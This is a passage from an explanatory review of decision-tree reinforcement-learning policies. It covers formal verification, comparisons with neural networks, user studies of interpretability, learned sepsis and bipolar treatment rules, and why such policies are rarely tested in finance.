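Much of the improvement came from repeated retraining and verification, with or without counterexamples. Counterexamples mainly sped up the improvement. On CartPole, two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten without. The final CartPole figures are lower bounds because 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without them ran out of memory. In 32 of the 48 matched pairs, the two methods ended equal or the researchers could not tell which was better.

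On CartPole, the longer proofs also came with a lower return. The researchers suggest this is because retraining episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. If so, the retrained trees may have become safer early in an episode and worse later. No CartPole tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. On MountainCar, by contrast, most runs ended with a complete proof, and the return rose.

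False alarms appear to be rare on MountainCar. In a separate test with wider starting intervals, 98.6 per cent of the intervals without a proof contained an actual episode in which the car failed to reach the goal. False alarms matter more on CartPole. The researchers took the parts of the starting box that led to the first violation, divided each into 16 smaller boxes and repeated the analysis. This let them verify more steps in 16 of 21 cases. Smaller boxes make the analysis more precise, but there are more of them to process.

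### Are neural networks still much harder to verify?

In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. While the same units stay positive, the network's output is a linear formula, so these networks also divide the state space into regions. But two layers of 64 units have 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible combinations of positive and zero outputs. Most of these never occur, and verification software has to rule them out. For a tree, one pass through the leaves is enough to check whether it ever takes a given action in a given box of states.

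Newer tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose two units both compute max(0, h − 0.5), and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. If h ranges from 0 to 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a tool that bounds the units separately can only place the difference between −0.5 and 0.5. Better tools express the bounds as formulas in h, so some of the error cancels. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the range of h and recalculate the bounds on each part. In this example, splitting at 0.5 removes the error, because both units follow the same linear formula on each side.

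*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared current tools on small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, CartPole and LunarLander. As the number of verification queries grew, bound-calculating tools consistently did better than exact solvers. The survey describes checks of a single decision as the most mature kind of verification for neural policies. The problem is still NP-hard, so some networks may take extremely long to verify, but Reluplex's 2018 times are no longer a good guide to what is possible.

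Kohler and colleagues also object that the 2018 comparison used very different software for trees and networks. The difference in time may partly reflect the quality of the programs. The network was also not the one the tree had copied, so the two policies may have differed in other ways. In their own experiment, Kohler and colleagues asked 500 random questions per task about networks of different sizes, and the smaller networks were much faster to verify. They didn't time any trees. A fair test would compare a small tree with a small network that earns the same return, using the best current tool for each.

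Trees keep a clear advantage in listing all the states in which a policy takes a certain action. For a tree, this is the list of leaves with that action. For a network, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft task. A faster method, PREMAP, found 91 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. On LunarLander, PREMAP found only 75 per cent in 85 seconds. An engineer who wants to correct a policy needs this list, because a single counterexample doesn't show how far the problem extends.

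#### Proofs about networks over many steps

Networks are also harder to verify over many steps, but it's difficult to say by how much. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) verified networks with two layers of 32 or 64 units. Their policies choose actions probabilistically, so they computed upper bounds on the probability of failure within a given number of steps. The table shows some of their best bounds, typically for the most steps they could check within a three-hour time limit.

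| Task | Steps | Upper limit on failure probability | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Avoid hitting the car ahead | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

The true probabilities may be much lower than these limits, because the method groups similar states and assumes the worst about each group. VESPA verified CartPole trees for more than 90 steps on average, and a typical check took three minutes. But VESPA ran on a data-centre graphics processor, while Bacci and Parker used an ordinary computer with four cores. The tasks and the questions were different too, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the trees.

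On MountainCar, *VESPA* cites two earlier proofs, one for trees and one for neural networks, that covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the starting positions. Networks did not obviously do worse than trees in that case. Other researchers have also used counterexamples to retrain networks, so the method isn't unique to trees. According to Marzari and colleagues, proofs over many steps still lack standard benchmarks, and the main obstacle is how quickly the number of possible states grows. Trees face the same obstacle, as the memory failures on CartPole show.

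### When the system has finitely many states

If engineers have a complete model with finitely many states, a network may be no harder to verify than a tree. They can run the network once in every state, store its actions in a table and use a model checker to calculate the exact probability of failure. A computer can run a small network in 500,000 states within seconds. A tree would make the policy easier to read, but it isn't needed for the proof.

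*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also starts from a finite model, but it proves a property of a shield rather than of a policy. For each action in each state, a model checker calculates the risk, which is the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold ε. If every action's risk exceeds ε, the shield allows only the least risky one. The agent can be an unverified neural network.

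In a motorway simulation, the researchers set the threshold ε to 0 and required a distance of 20 metres between cars. If the agent starts in a state with at least one risk-free action, the shield guarantees that it will never violate this rule in the model. A higher threshold gives a weaker guarantee, because small risks can accumulate over many moves. In a grid world with holes in the ice, they set ε to 0.075, so the shield would always allow a move with a 5 per cent chance of ending in a hole and no danger afterwards. An agent that made 20 such moves would have a 64 per cent chance of falling in (1 − 0.95²⁰).

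The decision trees in this work explain the shield. In the largest motorway example, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A tree with 57 nodes sorts the states by how dangerous they are, and further trees, averaging 45 nodes, show which actions the shield allows. People can read these trees to learn which actions the agent is allowed to take, but not which of them it will choose.

### When the model is wrong

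Every proof about what happens over time depends on a model of the environment, and even an accurate model can leave out something important. The tank model gives the level only at the end of each step. If the level is 1 and an inflow of 0.2 arrives before the valve opens, the tank overflows during the step, even though the model still calculates a level of 1 at the end.

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues addressed this kind of gap in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). *VESPA* describes their method as following sets of reachable states through a tree policy in continuous time instead of from one step to the next. Such a proof can rule out violations between two decisions, but it depends on the equations of motion being correct.

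Engineers can test how much a proof depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and repeating the calculation. As shown above, the tank stays safe if its level sensor reads up to 0.2 too low, but it has no margin for a weaker valve. If a worn valve drains 0.19 instead of 0.2, then at the highest inflow the level rises by 0.01 per step, and a tank at 0.8 overflows after 21 steps. Lowering the tree's first threshold would only delay the overflow. No change to the tree could prevent it, because the valve can no longer keep up with the inflow, so the tank would need a larger valve.

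## Can people understand these trees, and should they trust them?

In two small studies, people worked out a tree's decisions faster than a neural network's. Only one of the studies reported accuracy, and in it people also got more of the tree's decisions right. Neither study tested whether people understood the policy as a whole or could tell a good policy from a bad one. Experiments with a simpler kind of model suggest that seeing how a model works may make people worse at noticing its mistakes.

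### Tracing one decision and grasping the whole

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy does. Kohler and colleagues take the idea from Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates the effort of calculating the action for one state from the effort of reading the whole policy.

A policy can do well on one of these and badly on the other. A full tree of depth 10 makes each decision with only ten comparisons, but it has 1,024 leaves. A tiny network for the water tank, with two layers of two units, has only 21 learned numbers, but each decision uses all of them and takes 14 multiplications. The tree is easier to trace, while the network is far shorter. Lipton argues that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree.

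A short policy can still be hard to understand, though. Kohler and colleagues print one for MountainCar that consists of three formulas, where p is the car's position and v its velocity:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. A reader can check this with a calculator, but predicting what the car does at other speeds requires working out where the scores cross. At this position, the car pushes left if it is moving left faster than about 0.009, coasts if it is moving right faster than about 0.067, and pushes right in between. A tree could express that rule with two tests. But both limits shift as the car moves, which is hard to see from the policy's nine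 numbers.

### What happened when people tried

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a neural network and a decision list, which is a tree where every "yes" leads straight to an action. (The tank's tree is also a decision list.) Participants predicted each policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

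The 15 participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The order of the three policies by speed was also consistent across participants. The test statistic was 26, and its maximum of 30 would mean the order was the same for everyone.

However, Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, not how many predictions were right, so some participants may have answered quickly but incorrectly. They also simplified the network by reducing its weights to binary values and removing the nonlinear functions between its layers. This probably favored networks in the comparison, since participants who saw the full network afterwards consistently said they would have given up. But it also meant comparing two working controllers with a network that nobody would deploy.

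*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did count how many answers people got right. Its Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) have a short formula in each leaf, so they can choose a continuous action such as an acceleration. One leaf of the LunarLander tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. If the angle is 0.1, a reader who has followed the tests to this leaf gets 0.41 for the main engine and 0.48 for the side engines.

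In the study, 34 people did this kind of calculation for simulated cars. Each worked with an ICCT, an ICCT's rules written as paragraphs, and a neural network. For each model, they had to calculate an acceleration and a lane change from each of three sets of inputs, so a perfect score was six. They scored higher with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraphs than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 in each case). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly, so the advantage seems to come from the rules, not the diagram.

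Paleja and colleagues expected people to improve with practice, and to improve more with the tree. Instead, participants were fastest and most accurate on the first set of inputs. They may have become tired, or the first set may have been easier because it involved fewer cars. A picture of the traffic situation didn't help either, and ratings were slightly lower with it. This counts against the argument that people can use what they know about a situation to judge a readable policy. But the task required only arithmetic, and a person can calculate an acceleration correctly without considering whether it is sensible.

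The sample is also small. The main comparisons seem to use answers from fewer than 34 people, because each participant saw only one of two driving tasks and the comparisons cover only one of them, a stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan.

A tree may not be the best way to present simple rules. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of written rules. People answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and most preferred them. Software can easily print any small tree as a table with one row per leaf.

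None of these three studies was designed to test the plant operators, doctors or traders who would rely on such policies. Experts might do better because they know what the variables mean, or worse because they expect the policy to reason as they do. According to surveys cited by Kohler and colleagues, findings about interpretability hold only for a particular user group, application and definition.

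### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually measure proxies instead. Kohler and colleagues estimate the effort of tracing one decision by the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the program's size in bytes. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Otherwise neural networks would get faster times from software that does many multiplications at once, which no human reader can do.

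Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measured values regardless of size. With unfolding, trees ran faster than networks, but some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters, so the two measures, speed and size, reproduce Lipton's distinction.

Kohler and colleagues also checked which features of a task best predict how readable its good policies are. The number of state variables accounted for 81 per cent of the total importance in predicting inference time and 36 per cent in predicting program size. The number of variables in a task may therefore limit readability more than the choice of training method does.

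The evidence that these measures track human effort is indirect. They agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, but Kohler and colleagues didn't time people on the same policies. Inference time probably understates how much easier trees are to trace, because a computer multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them. A person sees at once that 0.72 is above 0.7 but needs much longer to calculate 30.83 × 0.02. Program size can also mislead, since replacing "s[0]" with "water_level" makes a program longer but easier to read.

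An operator may also have to consult a policy repeatedly while a process runs. When Kohler and colleagues summed inference time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between readability and return didn't change. But they warn that episode length can depend on the policy. In CartPole, for example, a policy that drops the pole immediately would look very easy to follow because its episodes would be short.

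Counting leaves is simpler. Ringer and Tokic chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how the program is written. But it does depend on the order of the tests, as the tank's three-leaf and four-leaf trees show, and it ignores the tree's shape. With 16 leaves, a balanced tree requires four tests before every action, while a decision list may require 15. Ringer and Tokic say it is still an open question how well their measure matches what people find understandable, and they call for user studies. Paleja and colleagues likewise find it unclear how a tree's interpretability relates to its depth and the number of variables in its leaf formulas. A limit such as 16 leaves is therefore a sensible rule of thumb that nobody has properly tested.

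### Tests that make no difference

Even someone who traces a decision correctly can misunderstand the reason for it. The four-leaf version of the tank's tree tests the inflow first. At a level of 0.8 and an inflow of 0.05, the path reads "inflow not above 0.1, level above 0.7, drain 0.2". The tree drains 0.2 at this level whatever the inflow is, but an operator reading the path might conclude that the low inflow is part of the reason and expect a different action when a storm begins.

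Some unnecessary tests come from training. Ringer and Tokic point out that the distillation method they use doesn't penalise splits that leave the action unchanged, and Silva and colleagues removed redundant nodes from the trees they printed. Merging neighbouring leaves with the same action removes many of these tests. It wouldn't help with the tank, because the two leaves that drain 0.2 are on different branches.

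Other irrelevant tests are unavoidable. For example, suppose a pump must stop if the pressure or the temperature is too high. The smallest tree tests one of them first, say the pressure, and tests the temperature only if the pressure is normal. When only the temperature is too high, the path still includes the pressure test, although the pump would stop at any pressure. Testing the temperature first moves the problem to states where only the pressure is too high. If a tree checks 15 such alarms in turn, the path to the last one contains 14 irrelevant tests.

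Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved in their 2020 paper *On Explaining Decision Trees* that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome. They also examined trees that standard software had learned from many public data sets, and most had paths with unnecessary tests. The argument applies to any tree, although the ones they examined classified data and didn't control anything.

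Fortunately, software can find a shorter reason quickly:

1. Start with the current value of every variable on the path.
2. Let one variable take any value, and list the leaves that the tree could now reach.
3. If they all have the same action, drop the variable from the explanation. Otherwise, restore its value.
4. Repeat this for the remaining variables.

For the tank at a level of 0.8, this removes the inflow from the reason and keeps the level. A decision may have several minimal reasons, and the one the software finds can depend on the order in which it tries the variables. Each is exactly true of the policy, unlike a surrogate's explanation. An interface could therefore show the operator the shorter reason and keep the full path for anyone who wants to check it.

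### When does understanding justify trust?

People are right to trust a policy if it acts well in the situations where they rely on it. A readable policy may still act badly in those situations, as the results from Paleja and colleagues on the I-94 task show. In this task, a car has to join the motorway, pass through traffic and leave at the right exit. A lane change is unsafe if the car tries to move into a gap that is too small or a lane that doesn't exist.

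| Policy | Learned numbers | Average return | Unsafe lane changes in ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 variable per formula | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 variables per formula | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 variable per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 variables per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 variable per formula | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
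| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The two trees with four leaves differ only in how many variables each formula uses. The simpler one attempted 30 unsafe lane changes, and the other attempted none. A participant could trace both without a mistake, would probably find the simpler one easier, and might well rate it higher. Ten drives are too few to rank the policies reliably, but the difference between 30 and 0 is hard to attribute to chance alone. The small network has fewer numbers than the best tree and earned almost the same return, so comparing the two would be a natural way to test Lipton's claim about compact networks.

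Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at supervising it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in both cases. Those who saw a formula with few variables were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who saw the formula were less likely to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

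These were linear formulas for pricing apartments, so the result may not carry over to trees that control a process, but it conflicts with the assumption that someone who can trace a policy will also catch its errors. In the pneumonia case described earlier, researchers found the dangerous rule about asthma by reading the rules when no patient was waiting for a decision. A plant might likewise gain more from having engineers review a tree before it goes into service than from showing an operator the path behind every action.

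The ratings in the studies by Silva and colleagues and by Paleja and colleagues can't settle this, because they record how people felt about a policy, not whether it deserved their confidence. A blinded test with planted faults, like the one proposed earlier for inspection, could settle it if reviewers also said whether they would let each policy run. If trees only made reviewers more trusting, they might approve 60 per cent of the sound networks and 50 per cent of the faulty ones, but 90 per cent of the sound trees and 80 per cent of the faulty ones. They would be approving more policies without getting better at telling sound ones from faulty ones. If they instead approved 90 per cent of the sound trees and 20 per cent of the faulty ones, that would show that reading the trees had helped.

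## How far has the idea been carried in medicine and finance?

In medicine, statisticians have learned short treatment rules from data that a doctor can read in a minute. A computer scientist has also verified a policy for treating sepsis, but that policy is a neural network, not a tree. None of these studies tested a learned tree by using it to guide the treatment of new patients. The evidence in finance is even more limited.

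### Learning from old records

The tank's controller can learn by trial and error in simulation, where floods do no harm. Experimenting on patients in this way would be "both unethical and impractical", as Pace, Chan and van der Schaar write in *POETREE* (2022), so researchers learn treatment policies from records of what doctors did and what happened next.

Such records can mislead, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, and its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

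| | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 48 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 19 | 80 | 72 |

Survival was higher with the drug in both groups, but the drug looks harmful in the totals because 67 of the 100 treated patients survived, compared with 80 of the 100 untreated ones. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing each patient's weight by the probability of the treatment that patient received. A severe case who got the drug counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a mild case who got it counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The estimated survival is (48 × 1.25 + 19 × 5)/200 = 77.5 per cent if everyone gets the drug and (8 × 5 + 72 × 1.25)/200 = 65 per cent if nobody does.

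The correction works only if the records show which cases were severe. If a doctor judged severity by looking at the patient and never wrote it down, no weighting can recover that judgment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a recent review, makes this objection to learned sepsis policies in general and concludes that most of their recommendations are still hypotheses to investigate rather than prescriptions.

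Researchers also use old records to score a finished policy, giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. The score can be badly wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are stable, and 95 per cent of them survive. The other 100 are critical. All of them are treated, and half survive. Now suppose a policy agrees with the doctors about stable patients but withholds all treatment from critical ones. No critical patient in the records went untreated, so all 100 get a weight of zero. The policy's estimated survival rate is therefore 95 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the doctors.

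*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* warns of this kind of error in sepsis, where a policy that never treats critical patients could get a misleadingly high score. A doctor who read the rule "if the patient is critical, give nothing" would reject it at once. This is a strong reason to want readable policies in medicine, where policies can't simply be tried out on patients and the scores used instead are unreliable.

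### What reviewers found in a sepsis policy

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg. They first give intravenous fluids and then, if the pressure stays too low, vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40 per cent of patients given vasopressors die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments.

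The best-known learned policy for this problem is the AI Clinician, from Imperial College London. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, split into four-hour blocks. They assigned each block to one of 750 states. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists the 48 variables used to define the states, including vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment given so far. The policy chooses one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, for 25 possible actions, and was trained to maximise 90-day survival.

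The AI Clinician's policy is a table of 750 states with one action for each. A doctor can read every row but would learn little from one like "state 412: moderate fluids, no vasopressor", because state 412 is a cluster of patients who resemble each other across dozens of measurements. A decision tree would at least show which measurements matter and at what values.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that systems like this could reduce deaths from around 13 per cent to around 5 per cent. It also calls the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient "largely unknowable", so even an expert may be unable to say whether a particular dose was right. Some doses are clearly dangerous, though, and Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked the AI Clinician for four of them in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some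 of the system's developers, first counted how often human doctors had chosen each of the four.

| Hazardous choice | Recorded situations where it could arise | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
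| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the four situations, and in the third row of the table the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The team then added a penalty to the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the policy, which reduced its total to 18,929.

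That is an improvement of only about 6 per cent on the original policy. A penalty makes a dangerous action less attractive but doesn't forbid it. A shield or one extra rule at the top of a tree could forbid it, such as "if mean blood pressure is below 55, give at least a low vasopressor dose". Doctors would have to agree that the rule is right before it was added. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and note that some patients with brain injuries need high pressure. A written rule lets doctors debate such exceptions before anyone is treated.

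Some faults would go unnoticed in that review. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that hospitals can't electronically record the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath. A policy working from incomplete fluid records might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. The rule "if fluid balance is low, give fluid" looks sensible, and the error is in the recorded fluid balance.

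### A verified sepsis policy that isn't a tree

In February 2026, Gross published *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The tool COOL-MC runs a trained policy in every state the policy can reach and passes the resulting model to Storm, the model checker mentioned earlier. The policy in this study is a neural network with four layers of 512 units and roughly 825,000 learned parameters.

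The patients were simulated. Gross used ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records in much the same way as the AI Clinician's model, with 716 patient states and the same 25 actions. Storm first calculated what any policy could achieve in this model:

- The probability of survival is at most 87.5 per cent and at least 63.3 per cent.
- The probability of surviving without ever entering the worst quarter of organ-failure scores is at most 46.7 per cent.
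- At least 52.7 per cent of patients have low blood pressure at some point, whatever the treatment.
- At least 5 per cent die without ever having a severe organ-failure score.

Under the best policy in this model, therefore, 12.5 per cent of patients still die. That is well above the optimistic estimate of 5 per cent, though the two figures come from different analyses and may not cover comparable patients.

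Gross then trained the network to imitate Storm's best policy and refined it with reinforcement learning, during which a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. As expected after such training, the finished network reached the maximum survival probability of 87.5 per cent. The model checker also showed how the policy treats patients. About 22 per cent survive without receiving any fluids or vasopressors. At some point in their treatment, 54 per cent receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors, and 10 per cent receive the maximum dose of both.

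Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival probability. It fell most without the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, and a separate test ranked the same variable as the most important in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This strategy could fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently.

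This is still a conjecture, since Gross didn't try the policy on other patients. With only 716 patient states, the network may be using the last dose mainly to tell states apart. Removing it would then make the states harder to distinguish without revealing much about the network's reasoning. A tree would show directly where it tests the last dose and how the result affects its decision. Gross didn't train one, so the study doesn't show how large a tree would have to be to match the network's survival rate.

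The survival figure is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimated from records. Suppose ten doses are equally good in some state, with a true survival rate of 80 per cent, and the records contain 20 patients for each. There is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one dose will, by luck, show a survival rate of 90 per cent or more. A solver seeking the best dose will pick that one and report its inflated rate. The best achievable survival calculated from a model like this may therefore be too high. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross repeats the benchmark creators' warning against using it to guide treatment.

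### Readable rules from statistics

Statisticians have studied treatment policies for years under the name "dynamic treatment regimes". *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines a regime as a sequence of decision rules that adapt to a patient's changing condition. A regime usually has only two or three decisions. The optimal regime is the one that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it.

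Tao, Wang and Almirall (2018), in *Tree-based reinforcement learning for estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, grow such a policy directly as a tree. Their algorithm, T-RL, chooses splits that would improve the average outcome if each side received its best treatment, whereas an ordinary tree algorithm chooses splits that separate patients with different outcomes. In the drug example above, splitting the patients by severity gains nothing, because the drug is better on both sides. But if the drug reduced survival in mild cases from 90 to 80 per cent, overall survival would be 70 per cent if everyone received it and 75 per cent if only severe cases did, so T-RL would split by severity.

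T-RL makes these estimates by combining the weighting described earlier with a model that predicts outcomes. This combination protects against some errors in either part. T-RL learns the last decision first, then learns the earlier ones assuming that the later ones will be optimal.

Tao and colleagues used the method to find treatment rules for adolescents with substance use disorders, and *Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* applied it to records of finger amputations. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) extends it to studies that end before every patient's outcome is known.

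The latest extension, *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), also accounts for what patients want from treatment. In simulations with two decisions, each among three treatments, it found the right pair of treatments for more than 80 per cent of patients, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. It did about 10 per cent better when the true best rule was a tree, which is not guaranteed for real patients.

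#### Two rules for bipolar disorder

Other statisticians prefer decision lists, like the tank's tree. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, first fit a flexible model that predicts the outcome of every treatment for every patient. They then replace it with a list, one rule at a time, and choose each rule so that it gives up as little as possible. The loss from a rule that gives treatment a to the patients in region R is

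(1/n) × the sum, over patients in R, of [Q(x, best treatment) − Q(x, a)],

where n is the number of patients and Q(x, a) is the predicted outcome for patient x under treatment a. VIPER weights states by a similar loss. Each rule may test at most two variables.

In simulations, the lists did well against methods that produce unreadable policies. In the hardest test, which had ten decisions with seven treatments each, the lists scored 23.7 with data from 100 patients, compared with 17.8 for random forests, which average many trees. With 400 patients, the lists scored 26.8 and random forests 24.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simple rules generalise better, which would matter most when data is scarce, as it usually is in clinical trials. A linear method did slightly better than the lists when the simulated outcomes followed linear formulas.

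They also applied the method to a real trial of bipolar disorder. All patients took mood stabilisers, and the trial randomly added one of two antidepressants, bupropion or paroxetine, or a placebo. Patients on the placebo who hadn't improved after six weeks were randomly assigned to one of the antidepressants. The learned rule for the first decision was:

- If the depression score is above 8.625, give bupropion.
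- Otherwise, if the score is at most 4.875 and the patient is not white, give paroxetine.
- Otherwise, give the placebo.

The rule for the second decision is to give bupropion if the elevated mood score is at most 0.875 or the depression score is above 8.5, and paroxetine otherwise.

Because the trial assigned treatments at random, these rules avoid the problem of doctors treating the sickest patients differently. But the first rule depends on the patient's race, which anyone reading it will notice. That dependence may reflect a real difference, chance in a small number of patients, or something else that correlates with race in the data. Many doctors would refuse to apply the rule without further evidence, and a hospital's lawyers might object. In a neural network, the same dependence could have gone unnoticed.

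Zhang and colleagues regard a learned regime as a source of hypotheses for further research, so a rule can be useful by raising a good question. They don't propose that doctors start using the rules, and in an earlier paper on decision lists they asked that clinicians scrutinise every regime for scientific validity.

### Trees that imitate doctors

Pace and colleagues use POETREE to describe what doctors already do, not to find better treatments. One use is to compare how hospitals treat similar patients. The method trains a soft tree to predict each decision and then reduces each test to one variable. The tree also passes a summary of the patient's history to the next visit, so its tests can change over time.

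They tried it on 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study, where it predicted whether a doctor would order a brain scan, and on 4,222 intensive-care patients, where it predicted antibiotic prescriptions. The table shows how often each model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" decision above a randomly chosen "no", where guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows five British clinicians' average rating of how well they could understand each model.

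| Model | Brain scans | Antibiotics | Understandable (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, no patient history | 0.53 | 0.50 | 9.3 |
| Neural network with history | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 | 8.3 |

The simplest tree was the easiest to understand, but it predicted doctors' decisions barely better than guessing. POETREE predicted them about as well as the network and remained readable, at least to these five people. None of the models predicted the decisions well, so even a clear tree only partly explains how doctors decide.

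This matters for one use that Pace and colleagues suggest, finding mistakes in care. In 8.4 per cent of visits, which they call anomalous, the tree gave a probability of at least 90 per cent that the doctor would order a scan, but the doctor didn't. Even a well-calibrated prediction of 90 per cent is wrong one time in ten, so some of these doctors probably had good reasons that the data doesn't contain. A policy that imitates doctors also copies their mistakes, and a reader has to spot them.

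### Why there is no trial yet

A proper test of a treatment policy would randomly assign patients to the policy or to usual care. Suppose 20 per cent of patients die under usual care and the policy reduces this to 17 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few hospitals would attempt this for a policy derived only from old records, and the result might no longer apply if the policy were retrained.

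The newest work is at the same stage. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, an August 2026 study of steroid dosing, describes its policy as "hypothesis generating decision support rather than a causal treatment rule" and calls for prospective trials. A tree has a practical advantage in such trials because an ethics committee could read the exact rule before approving the trial, and doctors could follow it on paper.

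### Trading and credit

Papers in this literature often cite finance as a reason for wanting readable policies but rarely test them there. Brown and Petrik, for example, name it alongside healthcare but test their trees only on balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley. The closest work to finance they cite is from 2000, when Sridharan and Tesauro combined reinforcement learning with regression trees to automate pricing decisions. There seems to be nothing in trading, order execution or lending comparable to the bipolar or sepsis studies. Lenders use trees to predict who will default, but a prediction is only one input to a policy that decides whom to lend to, how much and when to raise a limit.

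Markets also make proofs less useful. Suppose a fund's tree sells everything as soon as its loss reaches 5 per cent, and in ten years of records the price never fell by more than 1 per cent between two steps. The fund can then prove that it never loses more than 6 per cent. In the worst case, the loss is just under 5 per cent before a step and the price then falls by 1 per cent, which leaves 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 of the money. But the historical prices don't include the effect of the fund's own sale. If selling everything pushes the price down by another 2 per cent, the loss is 7.8 per cent. If other funds follow similar rules, one fund's sale can trigger the next, and the price may fall much further than in the records.

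In a market, other people respond to the policy, whereas the tank's inflow doesn't depend on what the valve does. A readable policy can make this problem worse, because a competitor who learns that the fund sells at a loss of 5 per cent can sell first. Similarly, if a lender's tree tests whether applicants have more than three credit cards, some will cancel a card without becoming any more likely to repay. A fund or lender would therefore want its own staff and its supervisor to be able to read the tree, but not the public.

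Lenders' records have a gap much like the one in medicine. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has little evidence about the kinds of applicants it has always refused. A tree trained on these records can have a leaf for such applicants that looks sensible but is based on almost no data.

### What supervisors and the law require

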